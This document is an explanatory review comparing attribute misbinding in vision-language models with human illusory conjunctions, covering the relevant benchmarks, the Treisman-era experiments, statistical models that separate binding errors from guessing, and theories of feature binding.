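# Attribute misbinding in vision-language models, compared with human feature binding

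## What is feature binding, and what counts as a misbinding?

Feature binding is the process by which a visual system represents which features belong to the same object. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same four features as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle: red, blue, square and circle. A system that kept only a list of features could not tell the two pictures apart. It also needs to record which color goes with which shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain binds features, a question they call the binding problem.

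The problem also arises in vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text, coordinates or actions. A VLM can detect every colour and every shape in a picture and still attach a colour to the wrong object. This error is a misbinding, in which one object is given a feature that belongs to another object in the same scene. People make what looks like the same mistake under some conditions, and psychologists call the human version an illusory conjunction.

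### Features, objects and binding information

A feature is one property of an object, such as its colour, shape, size or position. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference between listing features and binding them. It describes a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F has an entry for every possible feature, and the object code O has an entry for every possible object, meaning a particular combination of features. With two colours and two shapes, both pictures above have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1), but their object codes differ. If the entries stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the first picture has (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 1, 0). Anyone who knows the object code can work out the feature code, but not the other way round, because seven different sets of objects have the feature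 code (1, 1, 1, 1).

Binding information is then the amount that a representation Z, meaning some set of vectors inside a model, reveals about the object code:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. If the two pictures are equally likely, telling them apart takes one bit, and the feature list provides none of it. This shortfall grows quickly as scenes contain more objects. In one of Huang and colleagues' test sets, each image has 18 objects drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. Uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, and knowing exactly which features were present would remove only 7.0 of them. The other 32.9 bits are entirely uncertainty about which features go together.

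This definition requires that no two objects have exactly the same features. Position therefore counts as a feature like any other, since two identical red squares in a scene differ only in location. The definition doesn't specify how a system stores objects. A brain or a model might keep a separate unit for each combination of features, or reuse the same units for "red" wherever red occurs, and the measure applies to both.

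### How a picture passes through a vision-language model

A VLM begins by cutting the image into small square tiles. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, could process these tiles much as it processes words. An image of H by W pixels yields HW/P² tiles, each P pixels on a side. The models trained in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) split an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tiles of 14 by 14. The network flattens each tile into a list of numbers, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the tile's place in the image. The result is a patch token, the vector that represents that tile inside the model.

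The patch tokens then pass through the image encoder, a stack of layers in which every token gathers information from the others. A token that began as a few pixels of a car's paint can end up containing information about the rest of that car, and perhaps about the car parked next to it.

A small network called the projection then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model accepts. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the projection has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into a single token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model receives these tokens in one sequence with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token.

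Image information reaches the text tokens through attention. At each layer, a text token produces a query vector q, and every token before it has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The text token receives a weighted sum of the values, with larger weights where the key better matches the query (in proportion to the exponential of q·kᵢ, up to a scaling constant). To answer "What colour is the leftmost car?", the model has to bring colour information to the text tokens from the tiles that show that car, or from other tokens to which earlier layers have copied it.

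The order of the sequence constrains how this can happen. In most current VLMs, the image tokens come before the question, and tokens in the language model can attend only to earlier ones. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image tokens therefore contain only information from the image. The model has to encode the colours and locations of all the cars without any signal about which car will matter, and the text tokens have to pick out the relevant one afterwards.

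No part of this pipeline is designed specifically for binding. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) makes this point about several widely used open model families. It calls the result a binding bottleneck, because general-purpose attention layers have to attach a colour to the right object. This argument from design doesn't rule out that the models learn to bind, since attention layers learn many operations that nobody built into them.

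Vision-language models commonly combine an encoder, a projection and a language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, an open model from 2023, with standardising this design. Some recent systems drop the encoder and feed projected tiles straight into the language model; *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling among them. Brown and colleagues found that encoder-free models did worse than models with encoders on questions about images, even after the team enlarged the shared network by as many parameters as the encoder would have had. Binding is much the same task in both designs, though, because the model holds many tokens, each tied to a place in the image, and has to use the right ones when it writes about the image.

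Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network compresses the whole image into a single vector, another does the same for the caption, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. During training, CLIP learns to score the true pairings in a large batch higher than all the false ones. A list of what a picture contains is probably enough to find its caption most of the time, because few batches will include a second picture of the same things with their colours swapped. Training therefore does little to make the image vector record which attributes belong to which object, and no later step can recover what the vector omits.

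Many VLMs use CLIP's image encoder, or a relative of it, but take its patch tokens instead of its summary vector. Huang and colleagues trained small decoding networks on DINOv2-Large, another widely used encoder, and recovered about 92% of the binding information from the full set of patch tokens, but just under half from the summary vector. The decoders show what the tokens contain, but a language model may not use it. A VLM that misbinds may well have received the correct combination in its input, while a system working from CLIP's single vector often does not receive it.

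### Four ways to get a car's colour wrong

If a VLM is shown a photograph of three parked cars, coloured red, white and blue from left to right, and is asked "What colour is the leftmost car?", it can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Error | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invented colour | "green" | Nothing in the picture is green; the answer has no source in the image |
| Misread colour | "orange" | The model drew on the correct car but got its colour wrong |
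| Misbinding | "white" | The model located the leftmost car and attached its neighbour's colour to it |
| Wrong target | "white" | The model settled on the middle car and read that car's colour correctly |

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for spotting misbinding from the answer alone. When a picture contains several objects of the same class, each a different colour, a wrong answer about one object's colour counts as a misbinding if it matches the colour of another object in the group. If it matches none of the group's colours, it counts as an "out-of-set" hallucination. The benchmark applies the rule to 524 images with groups of three to six cars, cups, people or other things. It also varies the form of the question, so a model can misbind by giving another car's position when asked "Where is the red car?" or by wrongly answering yes to "Is the middle car red?"

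The rule is simple enough for a program to apply, and it turned up misbindings in all seven models that the team tested. However, it identifies only where the wrong colour appears in the picture, not how the model arrived at it. Both "white" answers in the table count as misbindings, but so would misreading a silver car as white if a white car stood beside it. A blind guess among the colours in view would often count too. The rule can also miss misbindings. If the neighbouring car were also red, a model that took its colour from the neighbour would still give the right answer.

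Misbinding is hardest to distinguish from choosing the wrong target, partly because position is itself a feature. A model that treats the middle car as the leftmost may have attached a location to the wrong object, which is a binding failure, or it may have misunderstood the question by confusing left with right.

Grading a model's explanation as well as its answer can help show whether it chose the wrong object or misread the right one. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific figures, where a question may require finding the right sample in one panel and reading its measurement in another. Fifteen models gave a brief explanation with each answer, and another model used human-reviewed reference records to grade the choice of object separately from the reading taken at the chosen place. In one case, Qwen3.5-35B used the human data instead of the mouse data but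 read the human plot correctly. Misreadings were the most common explicit error for every model, so wrong targets account for only part of the errors in such figures. The two kinds of error also responded to different help. On 57 questions, telling the same Qwen model which object and condition to look at, without giving the measurement, raised its success rate by 22.81 percentage points, while enlarged sections of the image alone did little. The method relies on the models' explanations, which may not match the computation that produced their answers.

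Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, use answer choices rather than explanations to distinguish wrong-object from wrong-value errors. They write a claim such as "the left car is red" as an assignment of an object, an attribute and a value, then create false alternatives by changing either the object or the value. A model chooses between the true claim and one false alternative. When the team replaced generic labels in the prompt with explicit ones, GPT-4.1-mini's judgments shifted more favourably on wrong-object choices than on wrong-value choices for material, size and colour. Other models showed the opposite pattern on some attributes. The same change in wording can therefore affect the two errors differently, and combining them into an overall score would hide the difference.

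### Why the usual scores cannot separate them

All four answers in the table score zero on ordinary accuracy, so two models with similar accuracy can fail for different reasons. Of the two commercial models in the study by Xu and colleagues, the slightly more accurate one also misbound more often. Accuracy can also miss errors in the explanations for correct answers. Lu and colleagues found explicit factual errors in the explanations for 8% to 57% of correct answers, depending on the model. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B chose the right option about T cells but attributed the treated samples to the control markers.

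Object-hallucination scores miss misbinding for a different reason. They measure whether a model reports content that the picture does not support. CHAIR counts objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. A system that listed every feature correctly but bound none of them together could do well on both. If a model calls the red car white, and the picture contains both a car and something white, a check for unsupported content does not detect the error.

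Chodavarapu found no empirical link between avoiding object hallucination and answering compositional questions, which require relating at least two pieces of visual information. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, but performed near chance on questions about spatial relations and counting. Across 200 images, accuracy on compositional questions had almost no correlation with the rate of object hallucination (r ≈ −0.05, 95% interval about −0.19 to 0.09). This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only a few questions per image and models could answer some of the compositional ones from the text alone. But it is consistent with the difference between the tests, since judging whether an object is present requires no binding.

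### Alike in appearance, or also in cause?

Even a clear misbinding has more than one possible cause. Veikherman and colleagues distinguish errors in which the model never encoded the necessary visual evidence from errors in which it encoded the evidence but failed to use it. Both lead to the same final answer. Similarly, several different failures could lead a person to report a red car as white.

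People and VLMs make similar binding errors, but this similarity alone doesn't show that the errors have the same cause. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) proposes that in both, objects that share features have overlapping internal codes, and the overlap makes the objects interfere with one another. If so, theories of human vision should predict which scenes a model will get wrong, whether a larger model will do better, and what kind of help will work. But a VLM receives an image as a fixed set of tokens and learns mostly from captions and other text, so it could make the same errors through a process that no brain uses. Human research would then still supply useful vocabulary and some well-designed tests, but a remedy that works for people might not work for VLMs, or the reverse.

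## When do people attach a feature to the wrong object?

Someone who looks at a red rose in a grey vase won't normally see a grey rose in a red vase. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) used a similar example in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* to introduce a prediction. If people join an object's features by attending to that object, as feature integration theory proposes, they should start to misbind features when a display is very brief or when another task keeps them from attending to each object in turn.

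### The 1982 experiments

In the first experiment in *The Priming of Visual Feature Integration and Illusory Conjunctions* (Smith, 1998), each display was a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. The letters came from the set T, S, N, O and X, and the colours were blue, brown, green, pink or yellow. People had to report the digits first, which drew their attention to the ends of the row, and then any coloured letters they were confident of having seen. The display lasted about a fifth of a second, followed by a mask, which is a pattern that stops people from processing the image after it has gone.

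In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, a later talk about this work, Treisman said that people reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct combinations. If the display held a green T, a blue S and a yellow X, someone might report a blue T. Psychologists score this as a conjunction error, because both features were in the display but on different letters. A brown T would be a feature error, because nothing in the display was brown. Xu and colleagues' rule for VLMs separates errors in the same way.

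Misreadings and guesses can produce conjunction errors, just as they can count as misbindings under that rule. Treisman and Schmidt used feature errors to estimate how many conjunction errors had these other causes. If someone gets the colour of the S wrong, two of the four possible wrong colours are elsewhere in the display (green and yellow) and two are not (brown and pink). The same is true of the letters, so random misreadings should produce equal numbers of conjunction errors and feature errors. If a person made 30 conjunction errors and 12 feature errors, misreading would account for about 12 of the 30, leaving 18 to explain. Treisman and Schmidt found significantly more conjunction errors than this baseline.

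*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) reports that misbinding also occurred when people only had to look for one particular coloured letter. When the target was a red N, some displays contained a green N and a red X, so that swapping their colours would create the target. Others contained a green N but nothing red. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of trials with the first kind of display and 22% with the second. When the target was present, they reported it 68% of the time. Misreading green as red could cause a false alarm with either kind of display, but only the first allowed misbinding.

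Treisman and Schmidt used a task with no fixed target to address the objection that people simply said yes more often when they had noticed both something red and an N. People saw five coloured letters and judged whether any two were identical in both shape and colour. The more ways there were to create a false match by swapping features, the more often people reported one, even after the analysis controlled for how many features matched overall.

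### Separating misbinding from guessing

The feature-error baseline works only if people who guess are equally likely to pick any of the possible colours, whether or not it was in the display. Suppose someone sees the S clearly but has no idea of its colour, and the display contained three of the five possible colours. Guessing among all five would give the right colour on 20% of trials, a conjunction error on 40% and a feature error on 40%. Subtracting the feature errors from the conjunction errors would leave zero, as it should. But the person may have noticed which three colours were present without noticing where they were. Guessing among those three would give the right colour on a third of trials and a conjunction error on the other two thirds, with no feature errors. The baseline would then be zero, and every wrong guess would count as an illusory conjunction.

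A multinomial model accounts for guessing more carefully. It represents each answer as the end of a path through a tree of possibilities, such as registering a colour or missing it, and finds the probabilities that best reproduce the observed mix of answers. *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception* (Ashby et al., 1996) combined this kind of analysis with a theory in which people misbind because they are unsure where features are.

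A simplified version shows how the estimate works. Suppose that a display contains a target and one distractor in two of three possible colours, and that the person always sees the target's shape. On a share s of trials, the person registers both colours and pairs them correctly with probability α. On the other trials, the person registers neither and guesses among the three colours. The expected rates are:

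- correct colour: sα + (1 − s)/3
- distractor's colour: s(1 − α) + (1 − s)/3
- absent colour: (1 − s)/3

If the observed rates are 66%, 24% and 10%, the 10% rate for the absent colour implies that the person guessed on 30% of trials, so s is 0.7. Guesses also explain 10 of the 24 points for the distractor's colour. The remaining 14 points are misbinding, which makes α equal to 0.8. An α of 1 would mean perfect binding, and an α of 0.5 would mean that the person knew both colours but paired them with the objects at random.

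Ro, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, fitted a fuller model of this kind, with separate probabilities for registering the target's orientation, the target's colour and the distractor's colour. Eighteen people saw a triangle and a diamond in different colours for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They first judged whether two letter Ts on either side matched in orientation, and then chose the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. They were right on 35% of trials. On 23%, they chose an illusory conjunction of the correct orientation with the diamond's colour, more than twice the average of about 10% for each of the other four options.

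The estimate of α was 0.58, close to the 0.62 and 0.65 from an earlier study with a similar task. Ro and colleagues conclude that many of the errors were probably true illusory conjunctions and not random guesses. The value is also close to 0.5, which means people who had registered both colours knew little about which belonged to the triangle. The model can't be used to determine whether they actually saw a triangle in the wrong colour or had both colours in mind, unattached to any shape, and picked one. The binding information was missing in both cases, but only the first would be an illusion in the ordinary sense.

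### Did people report the wrong object?

Even a perfect correction for guessing doesn't rule out wrong-target errors. Someone who reports a green T after seeing a red T and a green O may have mistaken the O for the T. Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, argued that this kind of confusion accounts for the apparent binding errors. Earlier experiments generally could not distinguish it from faulty binding, so Donk changed the task. In four experiments with the new task, conjunction errors between colour and letter identity didn't come from faulty binding. Two more experiments with a standard task produced the usual pattern of errors, which Donk attributed to confusion between target and distractor.

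Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, accepted that people sometimes confuse the two objects but argued that this doesn't explain many published findings. Donk disputed their reply the same year.

Some of the best evidence against Donk's explanation comes from errors in which people report a shape that no single object had. In experiments published in 1981, Prinzmetal asked people whether a display contained a plus sign. They reported a plus on 18.5% of trials in which one circle contained a vertical line and another contained a horizontal line, but on only 6% of trials in which both lines had the same orientation. Five of the twelve participants remarked without prompting that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines, although no display contained either. Treisman describes a similar result with dollar signs, which people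 often reported when a display contained S's and separate diagonal lines, and far less often when it contained only the S's or only the lines. These reports are hard to explain as correct readings of the wrong object, because these displays contained no plus or dollar sign.

The case is weaker for colour, the feature that matters most for the comparison with VLMs. Ro and colleagues chose triangles and diamonds because they share some parts. Pilot tests with more distinctive shapes had produced far fewer illusory conjunctions, as we would expect if people were confusing one object with another. But such confusion would not easily explain why people got the triangle's orientation right, since someone who had mistaken the diamond for the triangle would have had to guess whether it was upright or inverted. Both causes seem likely to contribute in many colour experiments, in proportions that probably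 depend on how alike the shapes are.

### What raises or lowers the rate

People usually misbind features of nearby objects more often than those of distant ones. Smith lists more than a dozen studies that found this effect. In one, by Wolford and Shum (1980), small tick marks inside squares sometimes appeared to move to the next square. Ashby and colleagues estimated the rate of misbinding at four distances, after allowing for guesses, and found that it fell as the distance increased.

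Treisman and Schmidt found no significant effect of distance, although their participants combined features from distant letters slightly more often than from adjacent ones. Cohen and Ivry (1989) found a distance effect in one experiment but not in two others, where digits stood at the ends of the display. Ashby and colleagues later reanalysed those data and found that a model with a distance effect fitted them better. On balance, the evidence favours a distance effect, though a demanding task at the edges of the display may weaken it.

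Hazeltine, Prinzmetal and Elliott (1997) studied where people think they saw an object that they wrongly report. Its apparent location depended on the positions of both objects whose features people had combined.

Grouping affects these errors even when distance stays the same. In Prinzmetal's plus-sign displays, the circles formed two lines, and the vertical and horizontal strokes could be in the same line or in different ones. In both cases, the strokes were equally far apart and equally far from the centre of gaze. People reported a false plus on 22% of trials when the strokes belonged to the same group and 15% when they belonged to different groups. For displays whose strokes could not recombine into a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%, which was not a significant difference.

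Findings conflict on whether people exchange features more often between similar objects. Treisman reports that people were just as likely to fill a large triangle with the blue of a small outlined circle as with the blue of another large triangle. However, Smith cites experiments by Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991) in which people exchanged features more often between objects with similar colours or letter shapes. This effect persisted when people could identify the individual features almost perfectly, so it can't have come only from mistaking one colour for another.

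Attention's role in binding is harder to isolate than the original theory suggests. The digit task increases illusory conjunctions in many experiments, but this alone doesn't show that attention has a special role in binding, because attention helps with almost every visual task. Treisman and Schmidt tried a stronger test by marking the target's location in advance, and conjunction errors then fell below the baseline. But they had also adjusted exposure times so that each person would give as many correct reports with the cue as without it. The displays lasted 89 milliseconds on average with the cue and 199 milliseconds without it. With the number of correct reports fixed, extra feature errors from the shorter displays would leave fewer conjunction errors. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?*, raised the same objection about exposure time and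 added that uncertainty about location and the delay before people reported had also differed between the two conditions.

Later experiments with location cues gave mixed results. Smith describes one in which Prinzmetal, Presti and Posner (1986) adjusted how long the display lasted so that people made feature errors at the same rate with helpful and misleading cues. People still made fewer conjunction errors when the cue pointed to the right place. Tsal, Meiran and Lavie (1994) found no such benefit.

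People can misbind features even when they aren't rushed. Prinzmetal, Henderson and Ivry (1995) showed the display for a second and a half, with the objects an average of 6.7 degrees from the centre of gaze, and monitored people's eyes to make sure that they didn't look directly at the objects. Conjunction errors were still significantly above the baseline, in a pattern much like the one from brief displays with a digit task. Poor information about location may therefore be enough to cause misbinding, even when people have plenty of time to direct their attention.

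Smith notes that Treisman reported in 1988 finding no evidence that familiar pairings of colour and shape, such as orange with the shape of a carrot, changed the rate of either correct reports or illusory conjunctions. Treisman and Schmidt had suggested that, without attention, people might fall back on such pairings. The null result comes from a small body of work, so it doesn't exclude a modest effect.

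What someone has just seen may have more influence. Before showing people a blue circle and a red triangle, Smith showed them either one of those objects or a mismatched one that combined their features, such as a red circle. The mismatched preview led to more conjunction errors. Verbal descriptions had a similar effect, which suggests that expectation played some part. In another experiment, the effect was significant only when matching previews were three times as common as mismatched ones. Previews of a single colour or shape didn't reliably change the error rate, and two other experiments found no significant effect when they compared previews of colour-shape pairs with neutral previews.

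### Patient RM

Brain damage can cause people to misbind features even in ordinary viewing. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman (1995) studied RM, a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, which lie towards the back of the head and help to represent space and direct attention. RM had Balint's syndrome, a rare condition in which people typically see only one object at a time and have great difficulty judging where things are. When shown two coloured letters, RM sometimes reported one letter in the other's colour, even when the letters stayed in view for as long as ten seconds.

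RM also had trouble judging whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. The researchers proposed that a single deficit in representing space could explain both problems. The case of one patient with extensive damage isn't enough to establish which part of the system does the binding. But Ro and colleagues cite other studies in which patients with parietal damage made unusually many illusory conjunctions, and *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* also cites an experiment in which stimulation that disrupted parietal activity caused these errors. For both the patients and healthy people looking at objects away from the centre of gaze, more viewing time did not guarantee correct binding when information about location was poor.

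### Perception or memory?

In Treisman and Schmidt's first experiment, people described the letters after the display had gone, so they could have seen every letter correctly and mixed up the colours before reporting them. Smith describes an experiment in which Virzi and Egeth (1984) showed people the word "brown" in red ink and the word "heavy" in green ink. People sometimes reported the word "heavy" in brown ink. The brown came from the meaning of a word, so they must have made the mistake after reading it.

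Errors of this kind don't account for all illusory conjunctions. Illusory conjunctions also occur when people need only say whether a target is present or whether two objects match, which puts much less strain on memory. Ro and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the activity for illusory conjunctions differed from that for other responses between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the display appeared. They interpret this as the period when people bind features, after directing attention but before storing the object in short-term memory. They recorded from 18 people with 12 electrodes, so the results are better evidence of when binding happens than of where in the brain it happens.

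Memory nonetheless has binding errors of its own. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) showed people several coloured squares, removed them and then marked the location of one. People had to choose its colour on a continuous colour wheel. Sometimes they chose a colour close to that of a different square, an error now known as a swap. The researchers estimated how often this happened by treating the distribution of answers as a mixture of three parts:

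p(x) = (1 − β − γ) φ(x − t) + (β/m) Σ φ(x − dᵢ) + γ/2π

Here x is the chosen colour, as an angle on the wheel, t is the target's colour, and the dᵢ are the colours of the m other squares. The function φ is a bell-shaped curve around each colour, which allows for imprecise memory. The share of swaps is β, and the share of random guesses, which are spread evenly around the wheel, is γ. As with the multinomial model, swaps are separated from guesses by whether wrong answers cluster around colours that were in the display.

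Swaps became more common when people had more squares to remember. People often remembered a colour from the display but not which location it belonged to. Earlier analyses without a term for swaps had counted many of these errors as random guesses, which made it look as though people had forgotten those squares completely.

### What a machine parallel should look like

If VLMs misbind under the same conditions as people, experiments on them should find these patterns:

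- Wrong answers match features of other objects in the scene more often than misreading and guessing predict.
- The model can report the individual features correctly in scenes where it gets their combinations wrong.
- Errors become more common as objects move closer together, and more common within a visual group than between groups at the same distance.
- Adding objects to the scene increases swaps, and marking the target's location in advance reduces them.
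- An object's usual colour has little effect on which colours the model swaps.

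## Why would binding fail, and what does each theory predict for machines?

Theories of binding disagree about where human vision goes wrong, so they make different predictions about machines. They all start from the fact that a pairing of features is surprisingly hard to store.

### Three ways to store a red square and a blue circle

Suppose that a network represents each feature as a vector: r for red, b for blue, s for square and c for circle. The simplest way to represent a scene is to add up the vectors for everything in it. The two possible pairings then give:

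- red square and blue circle: (r + s) + (b + c)
- blue square and red circle: (b + s) + (r + c)

The two sums are equal for any vectors, because the order of addition doesn't matter. This is a compositional code, which uses the same units for a feature whichever object has it, and it doesn't record which features belong to which object.

The network preserves the pairings if it multiplies each object's features together before adding the objects. The product rsᵀ is a grid whose cells each contain one number from r times one number from s. If r and s are both (1, 0), and b and c are both (0, 1), the cells are as follows.

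| Cell | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| red × square | 1 | 0 |
| red × circle | 0 | 1 |
| blue × square | 0 | 1 |
| blue × circle | 1 | 0 |

Each cell stands for one combination, which makes this a conjunctive code. To look up the square's colour, the network multiplies the grid by s:

(rsᵀ + bcᵀ)s = r(s·s) + b(c·s)

Since s·s is 1 and c·s is 0, the answer is r, or red. But if the vectors for square and circle overlapped, so that c·s was 0.3, the answer would be r + 0.3b, which is mostly red with some blue. The grid would still contain the right pairing, but the lookup would also return some of the other object's color.

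Conjunctive codes need far more units than compositional ones. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, a compositional code needs 30 units and a conjunctive code needs 1,000. Adding ten sizes raises the totals to 40 and 10,000. A conjunctive code is also slow to learn, because the system has to encounter each combination. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system with a reusable unit for red can apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things.

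A third way is to bind features by location, repeating the 30 feature units for each place in the image. A red square on the left and a blue circle on the right become r + s at the left and b + c at the right. Swapping the colours gives b + s at the left and r + c at the right. To find the square's colour, the network finds the place where the square unit is active and reads the colour there. With 16 places, this takes 480 units, whereas a separate unit for every combination in every place would take 16,000. The places must stay separate, because if the network added vectors for "left" and "right" to a single total, the two scenes would again have the same sum.

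The patch tokens in a VLM resemble this location-tagged code, since each tile has its own vector marked with the tile's position. A VLM therefore doesn't have to compress a scene into one ambiguous sum. It could still misbind if two objects fall in the same tile, if the encoder mixes information between tiles, or if the language model retrieves information from the wrong location.

### Attention as the glue

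Feature integration theory, which Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published in 1980, proposes that early vision registers colours, orientations and other features across the whole scene at once, with a separate map for each kind of feature. Attention then selects one location, and the visual system joins the features registered there. Without attention, the visual system still registers the features but can join them wrongly.

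The theory predicts that extra distractors should barely slow the search for a red object among green ones, because one map is enough to find it. If only a combination of features sets the target apart, attention should have to move from object to object, and each distractor should add time. *Beyond binding* (Scholte and de Haan, 2025) rejects the theory's assumptions but acknowledges that experiments confirmed its main predictions: dividing attention increases binding errors, and people shift attention from object to object to combine features.

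In Guided Search, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues developed as a successor, binding still requires attention, but the feature maps determine where attention goes next. If the target is a green L among red Ls and green Ts, every distractor matches it in one feature and might score 1, while the target matches in both and scores 2. Attention goes to the highest-scoring objects first, but the scores are noisy, so it reaches some distractors before the target. This guidance explains why people can find some combinations much faster than they could by checking objects in a random order.

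Both theories leave open what attention contributes. People misbind the features of objects away from the centre of gaze even when they have plenty of time, so attention may reduce misbinding only by helping them locate each feature more precisely.

### Features in roughly the right place

According to the location-uncertainty account, which Ashby and colleagues formalized in 1996, the visual system registers each feature with an approximate position, then combines the features that seem to be in the same place. If the blue of one letter seems closer to the next letter, the system assigns the blue to that next letter.

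A simplified case shows how quickly the errors should fall with distance. Suppose that the system knows the positions of two shapes exactly, a distance d apart, but registers the colour of one of them with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. It gives the colour to whichever shape is nearer. The colour goes to the wrong shape when the error carries it more than halfway across the gap:

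P(misbinding) = 1 − Φ(d/2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the shapes are 2σ apart, this gives about 16%. At 4σ it gives about 2%.

The main support for this account is that people usually misbind nearby features more often than distant ones. The account also fits patient RM, who made binding errors and judged location poorly. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because grouping affects the errors even when distance is fixed. The formula above has no term for grouping.

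In a VLM, the nearest equivalent of σ is the size of the image tile each token covers. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used 448-by-448-pixel test images that became 256 tokens each, so every token covered a square 28 pixels wide. Small objects closer together than that may share a token. Larger objects can still be misbound if the model reads from the wrong region. Huang and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2024 study in which a VLM had to describe one block of a grid puzzle. It reported "a triangle with an X inside," combining shapes from two adjacent blocks. The example fits location uncertainty, but neighbouring blocks in such puzzles also tend to look alike, so a single case can't show that distance was the cause.

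### Firing together or firing more

Another group of theories tries to explain how neurons could mark features that belong together. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in the 1980s that they do this by firing at the same time. In the example above, the neurons for red and square might fire at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds, while those for blue and circle fire at 10, 30 and 50. The neurons for all four features are active during the same period, but their timing identifies the pairs. The brain could then reuse the same neurons for any combination of features and still keep several objects apart.

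Early recordings from cats supported the idea. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) recounts that neurons in the primary visual cortex synchronised more strongly when they responded to one long bar than to two short ones. However, this fast synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, and the neurons in a human brain that respond to a giraffe's head and legs may be centimetres apart.

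Roelfsema also describes a more direct test. Monkeys had to follow one curve with their attention, from the point they were looking at to its far end, and ignore a second curve. This requires grouping the pieces of one curve and separating them from the other. If synchrony did the binding, it should have been stronger between neurons responding to the same curve than between neurons responding to different curves. The neurons showed no fast synchrony. One monkey's neurons showed weak synchrony at a slower rhythm, but it was about as strong between curves as within one. In another monkey, this slower synchrony was absent.

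Roelfsema argues instead that neurons bind features by raising their firing rates. Some combinations, such as red vertical lines, don't need this process because individual neurons already respond specifically to them. But there are far more possible combinations than neurons. To bind the rest, the neurons that represent an attended object increase their activity, and the increase spreads through feedback from higher to lower brain areas and through connections within each area. The enhanced activity marks which features belong to the object. Scholte and de Haan credit this theory with correctly predicting that attention to one feature of an object also improves the processing of its other features.

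However, a higher firing rate can mark only one group of features at a time. If red, square, blue and circle all had enhanced activity, it would again be unclear which colour belonged to which shape. The enhancement also has to spread to the right features and stop at the object's edge. It can follow cues such as connected lines or matching colour, but where those cues are misleading, it could spread to a neighbouring object.

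Neither signal has an exact counterpart in a VLM, which has no spikes to synchronise. Feedback is the more important comparison. In Roelfsema's account, people can misbind when they lack time for feedback, and within a VLM's single pass, later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones. Roelfsema gives the example of DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model that drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe when prompted for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe. Because DALL·E 2 was generating an image from text, its error is only loosely comparable to a VLM's, but it shows that artificial networks can produce all the right features in the wrong combination.

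### The cost of reusing units

In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen attribute binding failures to compositional codes. Codes that let a system handle new combinations also overlap, so they interfere when the system has to use several at once. The researchers call this the "curse of compositionality" and think it also explains why people can handle only about seven items in several quite different tasks. The psychologist George Miller, to whom the title refers, noticed that similarity in 1956 and concluded that it was probably a coincidence.

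In the 30-unit code, a red striped square and a red striped circle share two of their three active units. In the 1,000-unit code, they share none. In a later version of the theory, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, codes also overlap because similar features have similar codes. If red and orange have similar codes, a system that has learned that red berries are poisonous will also avoid orange ones, but it will be more likely to confuse a red object with an orange one.

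Frankland and colleagues tested this trade-off in an abstract model with 65,536 items. Each item combined one of 256 values on each of two dimensions, which could stand for colour and position. In one task, the model had to decide which of two items was more similar to a probe. In the other, it received one feature of an item, such as its position, and had to pick that item out of a set. The chance of retrieving an item depended on how similar its feature was to the probe, with some random noise. Extending similarity across a wider range of values improved performance on the first task up to a point, but steadily reduced it on the second, especially with larger sets.

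The model stored each item with its two features correctly joined, so these errors came from retrieving the wrong item, not from losing the pairings. An answer could therefore contain another object's colour, which is the wrong-target error from the example of the three cars. The trade-off depends on noise. Without any, a system could use extremely narrow similarity and do well at both tasks. Frankland and colleagues found that very little noise was enough to produce the trade-off. An earlier version of their simulation had no noise term, and the computer's rounding errors produced it.

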